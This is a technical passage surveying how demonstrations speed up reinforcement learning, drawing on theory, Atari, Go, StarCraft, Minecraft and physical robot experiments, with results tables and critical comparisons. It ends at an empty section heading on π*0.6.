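Sun and colleagues also tested AggreVaTeD on simulated robots. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up, and a random policy will probably earn no reward within the 200-step limit. The two reward-only reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials, while AggreVaTeD ended up 5.8% better than its demonstrator. When the learners received only the positions of the links, the reward-only methods made no progress, and AggreVaTeD reached 92% of the demonstrator's performance.

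These results support the theory's explanation, since the reward-only learners failed where reward was hard to find. But they overstate how much experience imitation saves in total. The long-run costs for Acrobot came from a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the comparison leaves out the experience used to train it.

The parsing experiment has no such hidden overhead. The task was to find the structure of handwritten algebra in images by predicting which symbol each symbol depends on. The training data included the correct structures, so a program could compute good moves and their consequences. The scores below are the proportion of symbols attached correctly, using the ordinary gradient version of each method. Only the first network has a memory of earlier inputs.

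| Training | Network with memory | Network without memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AggreVaTeD, with long-run costs | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Cloning followed by reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| Cloning | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.256 | 0.227 |
| No training | about 0.15 | about 0.15 |

With memory, cloning achieved most of the improvement over reward alone, without using long-run costs. AggreVaTeD's advantage over cloning is less certain, because the test set had only 40 equations and the reported spread was about 0.1. Without memory, cloning did badly and using the long-run costs made a very large difference. A network that can't reproduce all of the demonstrator's choices will make some mistakes, and it can learn from the costs which ones to avoid.

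### Starting from demonstrated states

A recording shows which states a competent demonstrator passes through, though not how well other actions would have worked. If the learner can start its practice runs in those states, it can avoid most of the search. For the six-digit lock, it would start with five correct digits already entered and find the last one in at most ten tries. It would then start with four and find the fifth, and so on, needing at most 60 tries in total instead of up to a million.

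Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to the reinforcement learning step inside inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that in the worst case the usual approach needs at least on the order of A^H environment steps to get within half the maximum value of the demonstrator's performance. Their first algorithm works backwards from the end of the task:

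1. Start in a state that the demonstrator reached at step t.
2. Try a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps.
3. After many such runs, choose a policy for step t whose results match the demonstrator's under every candidate reward, as closely as possible.
4. Move back to step t − 1 and repeat.

The number of environment steps for each value of t is proportional to H³A²/ε², where ε is the allowed training error, so it no longer has an exponential term.

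The drawback is that errors can compound again, because every practice run starts in one of the demonstrator's states. If the method's average training error is ε, the final gap can be as large as εH², which is quadratic in the horizon H, like the classical bound for cloning. Swamy and colleagues argue that their method should still do better than cloning on many tasks, because it takes the learner's later mistakes into account. Suppose a kart's policy sometimes swerves right on the second bend. Cloning would still copy the demonstrator's line through the first bend, but a learner with practice runs would find that it is safer to keep further left there.

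They also propose FILTER, a compromise that starts some runs in demonstrated states and others at the normal beginning. Its gap is at most the smaller of εH² and ε′H, where ε′ is the error on complete runs. However, there is no proof that mixing the two kinds of start makes either error small. In their experiments, an even mix worked best for simulated walking and running, while starting only from demonstrated states worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder.

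All of this depends on being able to put the learner into a chosen state. That is easy in most simulators but often impractical with a physical robot, as *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves that some problems are exponentially harder for an ordinary reinforcement learner than for one that can query a simulator at any state and action. Some of the benefit of demonstrated starts may therefore come from the simulator rather than the demonstrations.

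*The Virtues of Pessimism* suggests that when a learner must start every episode from the initial state, it could assume from the outset that states outside the demonstrations have a low long-run value. A standard learner instead tries every other path to find out that it is worse, even if the inferred reward is high only along the demonstrated path.

### Mixing recordings with new experience

Another option is to keep the normal start and train on recordings and new experience together. Song and colleagues call their version Hy-Q. It repeatedly estimates each action's long-run reward from all the data, acts on those estimates, and adds the new experience to the data. The recordings keep a substantial share of every update so the growing amount of new data doesn't swamp them. Each recorded step must include the reward and the next state, so ordinary demonstrations, which contain only states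 and actions, are not enough.

Song and colleagues use a small example to show why recordings and new experience both matter. From the start, going left leads to a room where every action earns 1. Going right leads to a room where only one of two actions earns 1, but the recordings never show that room. Two sets of estimates fit the recordings equally well, and both rate the rooms as equally good. A learner with only the recordings may therefore go right and choose the wrong action. A learner that also gathers new experience can correct this mistake after one visit to the room.

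The general proof extends this reasoning. If the estimates are accurate both on the recordings and along the path the learner now takes, its policy is about as good as any policy the recordings cover. If they are inaccurate along that path, the new data will improve them. The total number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy is at most about

C² · V² · H³ · d · log|F| / ε²

where V is the largest possible total reward, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and d measures the complexity of the environment. C measures *coverage*, or how well accuracy on the recordings carries over to the states and actions of the best policy. If C doubles, the bound quadruples. If the recordings miss an essential part of the best policy's path, C may be infinite and the guarantee disappears. The recordings may also contain plenty of bad behaviour, as long as they cover good behaviour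 too. The proof further assumes that the candidate functions include the true values and the exact result of every update.

On the 100-step lock, Hy-Q used 500,000 recorded samples and at most 25 million new ones, 5 to 10 times fewer in total than BRIEE needed. Compared with an algorithm that already explores well, the recordings therefore reduced the number of samples needed by a constant factor, not an exponential one. Cloning failed because the recordings included random actions. Song and colleagues also cite a proof by Xie and colleagues that combining recorded and new data has no statistical benefit in the worst case when the learner treats every state separately.

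Coverage also helps explain when demonstrations should matter most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes coverability, the best coverage that any single dataset could provide for all policies at once. If a dataset with good coverage of all policies could exist, an agent can explore efficiently without having it, under assumptions similar to Hy-Q's. In the 20-level tree, no dataset covers all half a million leaves well, but one demonstration can cover the best path. Demonstrations are most valuable in problems like this, where good behaviour occupies a tiny part of a space too large to explore.

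A learner that receives no reward cannot entirely replace demonstrations with practice. Li and colleagues prove that such a learner needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward and ε is the allowed performance gap between imitator and demonstrator. Halving the gap quadruples that minimum, however much the imitator practises. Practice helps when demonstrations are few compared with the complexity of the possible dynamics.

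Even good coverage may not be enough if the environment has changed since the data was recorded. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) finds that the value of old data depends on both its coverage and the size of the change. If a robot now carries a heavier load, for example, many old recordings may be less useful than a few new ones.

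## Controlled experiments in games and simulators

Games are less artificial than the locks and trees in the proofs, and researchers can train the same program on a game with and without demonstrations. In most of these experiments, the agent learns from both the demonstrations and the reward.

### Ways to combine demonstrations with reward

The simplest way to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning is to start from a cloned policy and continue training it with reinforcement learning. If the kart already steers roughly like a person, its random variations stay near the track and are more likely to earn reward. But further training can overwrite the copied behaviour, and the agent may lose a skill before it reaches the part of the task where that skill earns reward. If the agent also has to infer the reward, its early estimates are inaccurate. According to *Coherent Soft Imitation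 Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023), optimising them undoes much of the benefit of cloning.

If the agent learns off-policy from a store of its past steps, a designer can also add the demonstrator's steps and their rewards to that store, as Hy-Q does.

Another option is to add a cloning loss to the reinforcement learning loss. Each update then pushes the agent toward both higher total reward and the demonstrator's recorded actions. Designers often reduce the weight on the cloning loss over time so that the agent can eventually depart from the demonstrator.

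A KL penalty compares the agent with the cloned policy instead of with the recordings. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − α · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s) )

where π₀ is the cloned policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. Designers also use this penalty as a safety measure, but its purpose here is to speed up learning. A cloning loss acts only in states that the demonstrator visited, while the KL penalty acts in every state the agent reaches. That gives the agent guidance everywhere, but in unfamiliar states the guidance may be bad.

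### When the cloned policy is too confident

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, showed that bad guidance of this kind can wreck training. Suppose both policies choose a steering value from a bell curve. The agent's curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cloned policy's has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The KL divergence is then

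log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½

If the agent's σ is 0.1 and its mean steering action is 0.5 further left than the cloned policy's, the divergence is about 1.6 when the cloned policy's σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 when σ₀ is 0.1, and about 1,300 when σ₀ is 0.01. The pull on the agent's steering is proportional to 1/σ₀², so a very confident cloned policy produces updates large enough to outweigh the reward.

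This matters more because the cloned policy can also be confident far from the demonstrations, where the cloning loss does not control its spread. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues found that the policy's spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. The penalty was therefore strongest where the cloned policy had the least basis for its choices.

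One experiment tested how the variance of a cloned policy affects learning, while holding the policy's average action fixed at one that earned 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and updates grew sharply, training became unstable, and the agent earned less reward. Smaller variances could not be tested because they produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

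Their remedy is to clone the demonstrator with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The agent then copies the demonstrator near the demonstrations and is free to explore elsewhere. On the door task, they tested cloned policies that shared the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, but took their variances from different models. The agent reached almost 100% success with variances from the Gaussian process but never passed 20% with those from neural networks, even when several networks were combined or the variance had a minimum of about 0.01. This is strong evidence that the variances caused the failure, at least on this task. The Gaussian process also slowed training, from 12 to 47 seconds per round on a simulated running robot with 15,000 recorded steps.

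Overconfidence is also a problem for Watson and colleagues, who use the cloned policy as a reward. Their reward is proportional to log(q(a | s) / p(a | s)), where q is the cloned policy and p is a prior that gives every action the same probability. With ten possible actions, p is 0.1, so the log ratio is about 2.2 for an action that the cloned policy takes 90% of the time and about −2.2 for one that it takes 1.1% of the time. In an unfamiliar state, the reward should be zero for every action, but an overconfident clone would make it positive for some arbitrary action. Watson and colleagues therefore designed networks that return to the prior in states far from the demonstrations.

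### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

One of the broadest comparisons covers 42 Atari games. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined pre-training, a shared store of steps and a form of cloning loss. Their agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the long-run reward that follows an action. In ordinary Q-learning, each update moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

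where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there.

This rule works badly on demonstrations alone, because the estimates for actions that the demonstrator never took are arbitrary. The maximum picks out the highest of them, and the error spreads back to earlier states. Hester and colleagues prevent this with a margin loss:

J_E(Q) = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

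Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the demonstrator went left, and the estimated values are 2.0 for left and 2.5 for right, the loss is (2.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 1.3. The loss is zero when the estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for every other action. The full loss adds the ordinary Q-learning error, the same error measured over ten steps, and a small penalty on large weights.

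Training goes as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in the store permanently.
2. Make 750,000 updates on the demonstrations, before playing at all.
3. Play the game, choosing the action with the highest estimate 99% of the time and a random action otherwise. Add each step to the store, replacing the agent's oldest steps when it is full.
4. Keep updating on a mixture of both kinds of step. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrator's.

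The agent replays steps more often when it predicts them badly, and it gives demonstrated steps a bonus. The chance of replaying a step is proportional to (error + b)^0.4, where b is 1 for a demonstrated step and 0.001 for one of the agent's own. The agent therefore replays a demonstrated step about 16 times as often as its own when it predicts both perfectly, but only 1.3 times as often when both errors are 1.

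A person played each game three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The agent without demonstrations used the same network and ten-step learning. Hester and colleagues also trained a cloned policy and averaged every result over four runs. The table shows seven of the games, with each agent's best average score over a stretch of three million steps.

| Game | Best human game | Cloning | Reward only | Reward and demonstrations |
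| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 196 | 1,863 | 12,362 |
| Breakout | 79 | 4 | 275 | 308 |
| Pong | 0 | −20 | 17 | 11 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

Demonstrations helped most at the start. The agent trained with demonstrations scored higher over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the reward-only agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. By the end of training, the reward-only agent had the higher score in 22 of the 42 games. Some of those differences are tiny, but in Video Pinball the reward-only agent scored five times as much.

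The lasting gains came mainly in games where random play seldom earns any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This agrees with the theory that demonstrations help most when exploration is hard. Even in these games, the agent usually scored far below the human player. In Pitfall, the best human game scored 47,821, while the combined agent averaged 57 and the cloned policy 183.

Hester and colleagues also report that their agent beat the best published scores in 11 games. Their own reward-only agent did even better in four of those games, so some of the improvement over earlier work must have come from changes other than the demonstrations. A different treatment of rewards may have contributed. Earlier agents counted every reward above 1 as 1, so in Private Eye a reward of 25,000 counted the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues used a logarithm instead, which turns those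 rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4.

How an agent uses its demonstrations also matters. On Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, agents that only added demonstrations to the replay buffer did much worse than agents also trained to copy the demonstrator's actions. R2D3, a later agent from *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, solved several of eight difficult tasks on which other methods, including some that used demonstrations, never succeeded in tens of billions of steps.

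Better exploration has since removed the need for demonstrations in Atari. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set without demonstrations, although the game it was slowest to learn took tens of billions of frames.

### A simulated hand

Atari agents choose among at most 18 actions. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tried a harder control problem, using a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. The hand had to move a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen in its fingers. A person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset recorded 25 successful demonstrations of each of the first three tasks.

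Cloned policies usually failed. The hammering policy, for example, could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used cloning as a starting point and then added a cloning term to each reinforcement learning update. In round k, the weight on the demonstrated actions is

0.1 · 0.95^k · (the largest advantage in the agent's latest data)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. If the advantage factor stays constant, the weight on the demonstrations halves about every 14 rounds. The demonstrations can still help the hand learn to strike the nail after it has learned to hold the hammer, but they have little influence by the time it performs as well as the demonstrator.

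The agent with demonstrations received a reward only for completing the task. Without demonstrations, an agent given the same reward learned nothing on three of the tasks, because random movements never succeeded. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore also gave the reward-only agent a carefully shaped reward. The table shows the hours of simulated robot time each agent needed to reach a 90% success rate.

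| Task | With demonstrations | Shaped reward only | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | 17 times |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | 8 times |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | 3.5 times |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 29 times |

The paper reports a saving of up to 30 times, but only the pen task comes close. A person could not easily demonstrate that task without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations came from an agent that had already trained for a long time on a shaped reward. The 3.3 hours exclude that agent's training. For tasks that a person demonstrated, the saving was still large, between 3.5 and 17 times. Using demonstrations also spared the designers the work of shaping a reward.

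The policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally and worked better when the ball's size or weight changed. They were less reliable in new positions. In a pilot test, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) trained the ball-moving policy on a strip of table 0.3 metres wide. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% of the time on a strip 0.5 metres wide.

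### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was first trained to imitate human players. Silver (2016) describes a network that learned from 30 million positions in games on an online server and predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. AlphaGo then improved through reinforcement learning and used its networks to guide a search through possible sequences of moves.

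AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced the following year, started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned by playing against itself. A single network estimates a probability for each move, p, and the likely winner, v. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations guided by that network and produces better move probabilities, π. Training then minimises

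(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner and the last term discourages large weights θ. The middle term is a cloning loss in which the search plays the part of the demonstrator. As the network improves, so does the search, and the network always has something stronger to copy. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed no *outside* demonstrator, but it did not do without imitation.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. The older program had trained for several months and ran on 48 specialised chips, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four.

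AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the 100–0 result does not measure the value of human games. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were each worth about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, finished 1,446 points above the version that played Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so AlphaGo Zero did not need human games to become the stronger player. The result does not prove that human games held AlphaGo Master back, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions.

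In their cleanest test, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's network on human games alone. This network predicted the human move 60.4% of the time on one test set, and at first it played better than the self-taught network. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves throughout, but it was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Among networks that copy people, higher accuracy goes with stronger play, as Silver and colleagues found with the first AlphaGo. But accuracy measures agreement with people, and a player that finds better moves than people do will agree with them less often.

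Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can look ahead without error. Every game also has a winner, even between two random players, so reward is never rare. But this learning requires a great deal of play. At around 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games contain roughly a billion moves, compared with the 30 million human positions that the first AlphaGo learned from.

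### Why AlphaStar kept its human games

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player sees only part of the map and has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. With imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning against a large group of other agents then raised it above 99.8% of human players.

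AlphaStar kept using the human games after cloning. A KL penalty held it near the cloned policy throughout later training, and it often received extra reward for following an opening from a human game. The openings gave it a variety of strategies to practise. Without them, an agent that plays against copies of itself can settle on a few strategies that beat its current opponents but fail against others. In tests on one map with one pairing of armies, agents trained without human data were far weaker.

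Those tests had a fixed training budget, so they do not show that human games are necessary. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex game with hidden information, beat the world champions in 2019 after learning without human games, though it used a hand-shaped reward and many thousands of years of simulated play.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Three designs can be compared in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of tools, mine and smelt iron, and then dig deep underground. An agent that acts at random almost never gets far through these steps.

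OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022), by Baker and colleagues, trained an agent on online gameplay videos, which do not record the players' actions. The team first paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from video. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the team trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

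Baker and colleagues then trained the cloned policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent found diamonds in 20% of ten-minute runs and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent that started from random weights, with the same controls and rewards, earned almost none. Training also required a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the cloned policy. Without it, the agent could forget how to use a furnace, a skill rewarded only much later, while it was still learning to gather wood.

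DreamerV3 did find diamonds from scratch. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the result of each action and used its predictions as a practice environment. Every agent they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million real game steps. The task was easier in some respects, because blocks broke faster and the agent could craft an item with one command instead of moving a mouse around a menu.

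In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent, Dreamer 4, using only about 2,500 hours of human play with recorded actions. The agent cloned the players, then practised inside a learned model of the game, and didn't play the game itself until testing. It did better than policies that only cloned the recordings.

| Agent | Human play | Game steps in training | Controls | Result |
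| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video PreTraining | 70,000 hours of video, 2,000 with recorded actions | 16.8 billion | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 20% of ten-minute runs |
| DreamerV3 | None | 100 million | Simplified | Every agent found at least one diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours with recorded actions | None | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 0.7% of one-hour runs |

The results in the last column are not equivalent. An agent that succeeds once in thousands of runs would meet DreamerV3's standard, while Video PreTraining succeeded in one run out of five. Video PreTraining also used by far the most data of both kinds. Its 16.8 billion steps amount to about 27 years of play at the game's normal speed, compared with about 58 days for DreamerV3's 100 million steps.

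The only closely matched comparison is in Video PreTraining, where the same learning method failed without human video. DreamerV3 succeeded in Minecraft without any video, but it used a different method and easier controls. Demonstrations and better learning algorithms can therefore partly substitute for each other, as they did in Atari. Dreamer 4 shows that recordings can entirely replace practice in the game, but so far with a low success rate.

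### Costs that a simulator hides

Simulated steps take so little time and compute that avoiding 80 million of them in Atari may not justify the hour a person spent playing. On a robot, the same reduction could determine whether the project is possible.

Simulated hours also leave out work that a real robot would need. To learn to move the ball, the hand trained with demonstrations made 10,400 two-second attempts, which add up to the figure of 5.8 hours. The simulator puts the ball back instantly, but if a person or a machine took ten seconds to do it each time, resetting would add 29 hours. The simulator also supplied the ball's exact position, which a real hand would have to estimate from cameras or touch. Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tried their method on a physical hand.

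These designs provide even less evidence about harm. Hester and colleagues stress early performance because an agent in the real world has to behave well from its first action, and their agent did start with higher scores. But a game score does not separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. An Atari agent can lose thousands of lives and still look efficient if it collects enough points, and the simulated hand could hit the table with the hammer repeatedly without being damaged.

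## Experiments on physical robots

Physical robots have to practise in real time. Adversarial imitation took 25 million environment steps to train a simulated robot to hop. A real arm that receives 30 commands a second would need almost ten days of continuous movement to take as many steps, not counting resets. Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan can't continue. By comparison, an hour of recorded demonstrations can be enough to train a useful policy for one task.

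### Teleoperation

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a program records the camera images, joint positions and commands. In leader-follower setups, the person moves a small "leader" arm by hand and the robot's arm copies its joint angles. Some teams instead steer the gripper with a 3D mouse. Either way, the robot can carry out every recorded action, which is not true of the motions in a video of human hands.

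### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model already trained on text and images. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs commands for the robot. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Gemma 3, with an 860-million-parameter "action expert". Given the instruction "make me an espresso", the model first writes the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert then uses a flow model to generate a block of joint and gripper positions, 50 for each second of movement.

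Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from web data and from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It learns to predict both the next step, described in words, and the demonstrator's actions. The action expert's errors do not change the weights of the vision-language model. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers continue training on demonstrations of the one task they want the robot to do. Most of this is behavioural cloning on a very large scale, and engineers hope that a model trained on so much data will need few demonstrations of a new task.

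### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested that hope on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations, which lasted 17 seconds on average, so the full training set of 200 contains 57 minutes of movement. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one, and Cowling tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

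Two of the four policies started from pre-trained vision-language-action models, one from Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 and the other from the much smaller SmolVLA. The other two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task without any earlier robot data. Zhao and colleagues designed ACT to predict blocks of actions. The table shows successes out of total attempts.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
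| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Pre-training clearly helped π0.5 when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got the ball between the gripper's jaws in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT did so in 6 of 60. With 100 demonstrations, ACT caught up and may have overtaken π0.5, but the difference between 37 and 30 successes could be due to chance.

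The flat part of each curve is hard to interpret. Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of updates, so a larger dataset meant fewer passes over each recording. π0.5 was trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. It may have stopped improving because it needed longer training, rather than because extra demonstrations didn't help.

Recordings of the attempts also show how the robot's behavior changed with more demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 it nearly always delivered the ball. With 25 or more, π0.5 almost always reached the ball, and most of its remaining failures came from poor grasps.

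SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy often failed to move the arm at all. The operator had waited a median of 2.8 seconds before starting each demonstration, and the policies had apparently learned to wait too. Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts when trained on the full recordings. After Cowling cut out the opening pause, it failed to start in 15 of 150, and the table shows these later results. SmolVLA was trained on the uncut recordings and failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts. When it did move, its success rate rose from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 66% with 50 and 71% with 200, so the apparent decline in its overall success rate after 50 demonstrations came from failing to start more often.

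The choice of which weights to train mattered even more for π0.5. Cowling first used low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of added ones, here 0.07% of the model. The resulting model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. After the whole action expert was trained on the same demonstrations, the model succeeded in 130 of 200. Low-rank adaptation might have worked with better settings, since a learning rate ten times higher raised one version from zero to five successes in ten attempts. A failed attempt to fine-tune a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

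### How much ten attempts can show

Robot studies often report only 10 or 20 attempts per policy, because each attempt takes a person's time. To measure how unreliable such results are, Cowling ran 12 pairs of tests, each pair testing the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements. The scores within a pair differed by two successes on average. The result changed on 40 of the 120 arrangements, close to the 44 expected if each attempt were an independent coin toss weighted by the policy's success rate. With ten attempts each, two policies must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with 40 attempts each, differences below about 25 percentage points could be due to chance.

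The large changes in Cowling's table are well beyond that limit, but they come from one task, one arm and one operator. The operator also knew which policy was running when scoring the attempts. A check against the recordings changed the scores of 27 of the 1,340 attempts and reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463, so scoring errors had little effect on the overall results. Lighting is a more serious concern. The room was dimmer in the tests than in the demonstrations, and dimmer for π0.5 than for ACT, which may have put π0.5 at a disadvantage.

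### Why long blocks of actions help

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that robots do better when they carry out several predicted actions before looking again, mainly because the policy lacks information that the human demonstrators had. People act on things like how long they have paused or which approach they have already chosen, which a policy can't tell from only the latest one or two camera images. On this account, a long block of actions helps because it commits the robot to one plan. The usual explanation is that long blocks limit compounding error.

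They tested this on four simulated tasks with policies that received two images and predicted 15 actions. With human demonstrations, the policies did best when they carried out several actions at a time. The team then replaced the person with an automated demonstrator whose choices depended only on information available to the policy. On all four tasks, the best policies then carried out only one or two actions before receiving new images. When the team added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated demonstrations for one task, attaching a table leg, longer blocks of actions worked better again.

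On the same task, they also reduced compounding error directly, using broader data and corrections on the imitator's own mistakes. If compounding error were the main reason for using long blocks, short blocks should then work best. With 100 demonstrations from the predictable demonstrator, blocks of four actions still worked best, so compounding error did matter when data were scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the preference shifted only slightly, and three rounds of 40 corrections also had little effect. This is good evidence against the usual explanation for that task when data are plentiful. But many robot projects have fewer than 200 demonstrations, and for them compounding error may still be a good reason to use long blocks.

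If missing information is the problem, a longer memory should remove the need for long blocks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot with two tasks: tipping a single pill out of a bottle, and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| Images the policy sees | Pill, 2 actions at a time | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions | Paper, 8 actions |
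| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

With so few attempts, the true rate behind the 90% could easily be 75%. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because it reverses in the same way on both tasks and matches the simulations. More memory was not always better, since policies with 12 images in memory did worse than those with 8 when carrying out two actions at a time.

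### HIL-SERL: practice with corrections

A longer memory helps a policy copy its demonstrator more accurately, but it does not give the policy any reason to work faster or more reliably than the demonstrator did. Several teams have therefore added practice with a reward. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, does this with a person standing by to help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it learns each task:

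1. Teleoperate the robot and train a classifier to recognise success from camera images. Its output is the reward: 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
2. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations and put them in a permanent store.
3. Let the robot practise, starting from an untrained policy, while a person takes over briefly when it gets into trouble.
4. Put the person's corrections in both the demonstration store and the store of the robot's own experience.
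5. Update the policy by off-policy reinforcement learning, drawing half of every batch from each store.

Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice, including resets and pauses, though fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks and subtasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer and assembling part of a car dashboard. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. For most tasks, both kinds of policy were trained with the same number of practice episodes and roughly as many corrections, so the main difference was whether the robot also learned from reward. The policies trained with reward were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6, because the discount factor favors finishing quickly.

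The person's help was as important as the reward. Luo and colleagues tested the system with parts removed on three tasks, and with neither demonstrations nor corrections the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, compared with 100% on both for the full system. It learned to flip an object in a pan without corrections. The person intervened often at first, but the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks for which the paper plots it.

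### π\*0.6: practice for a large model

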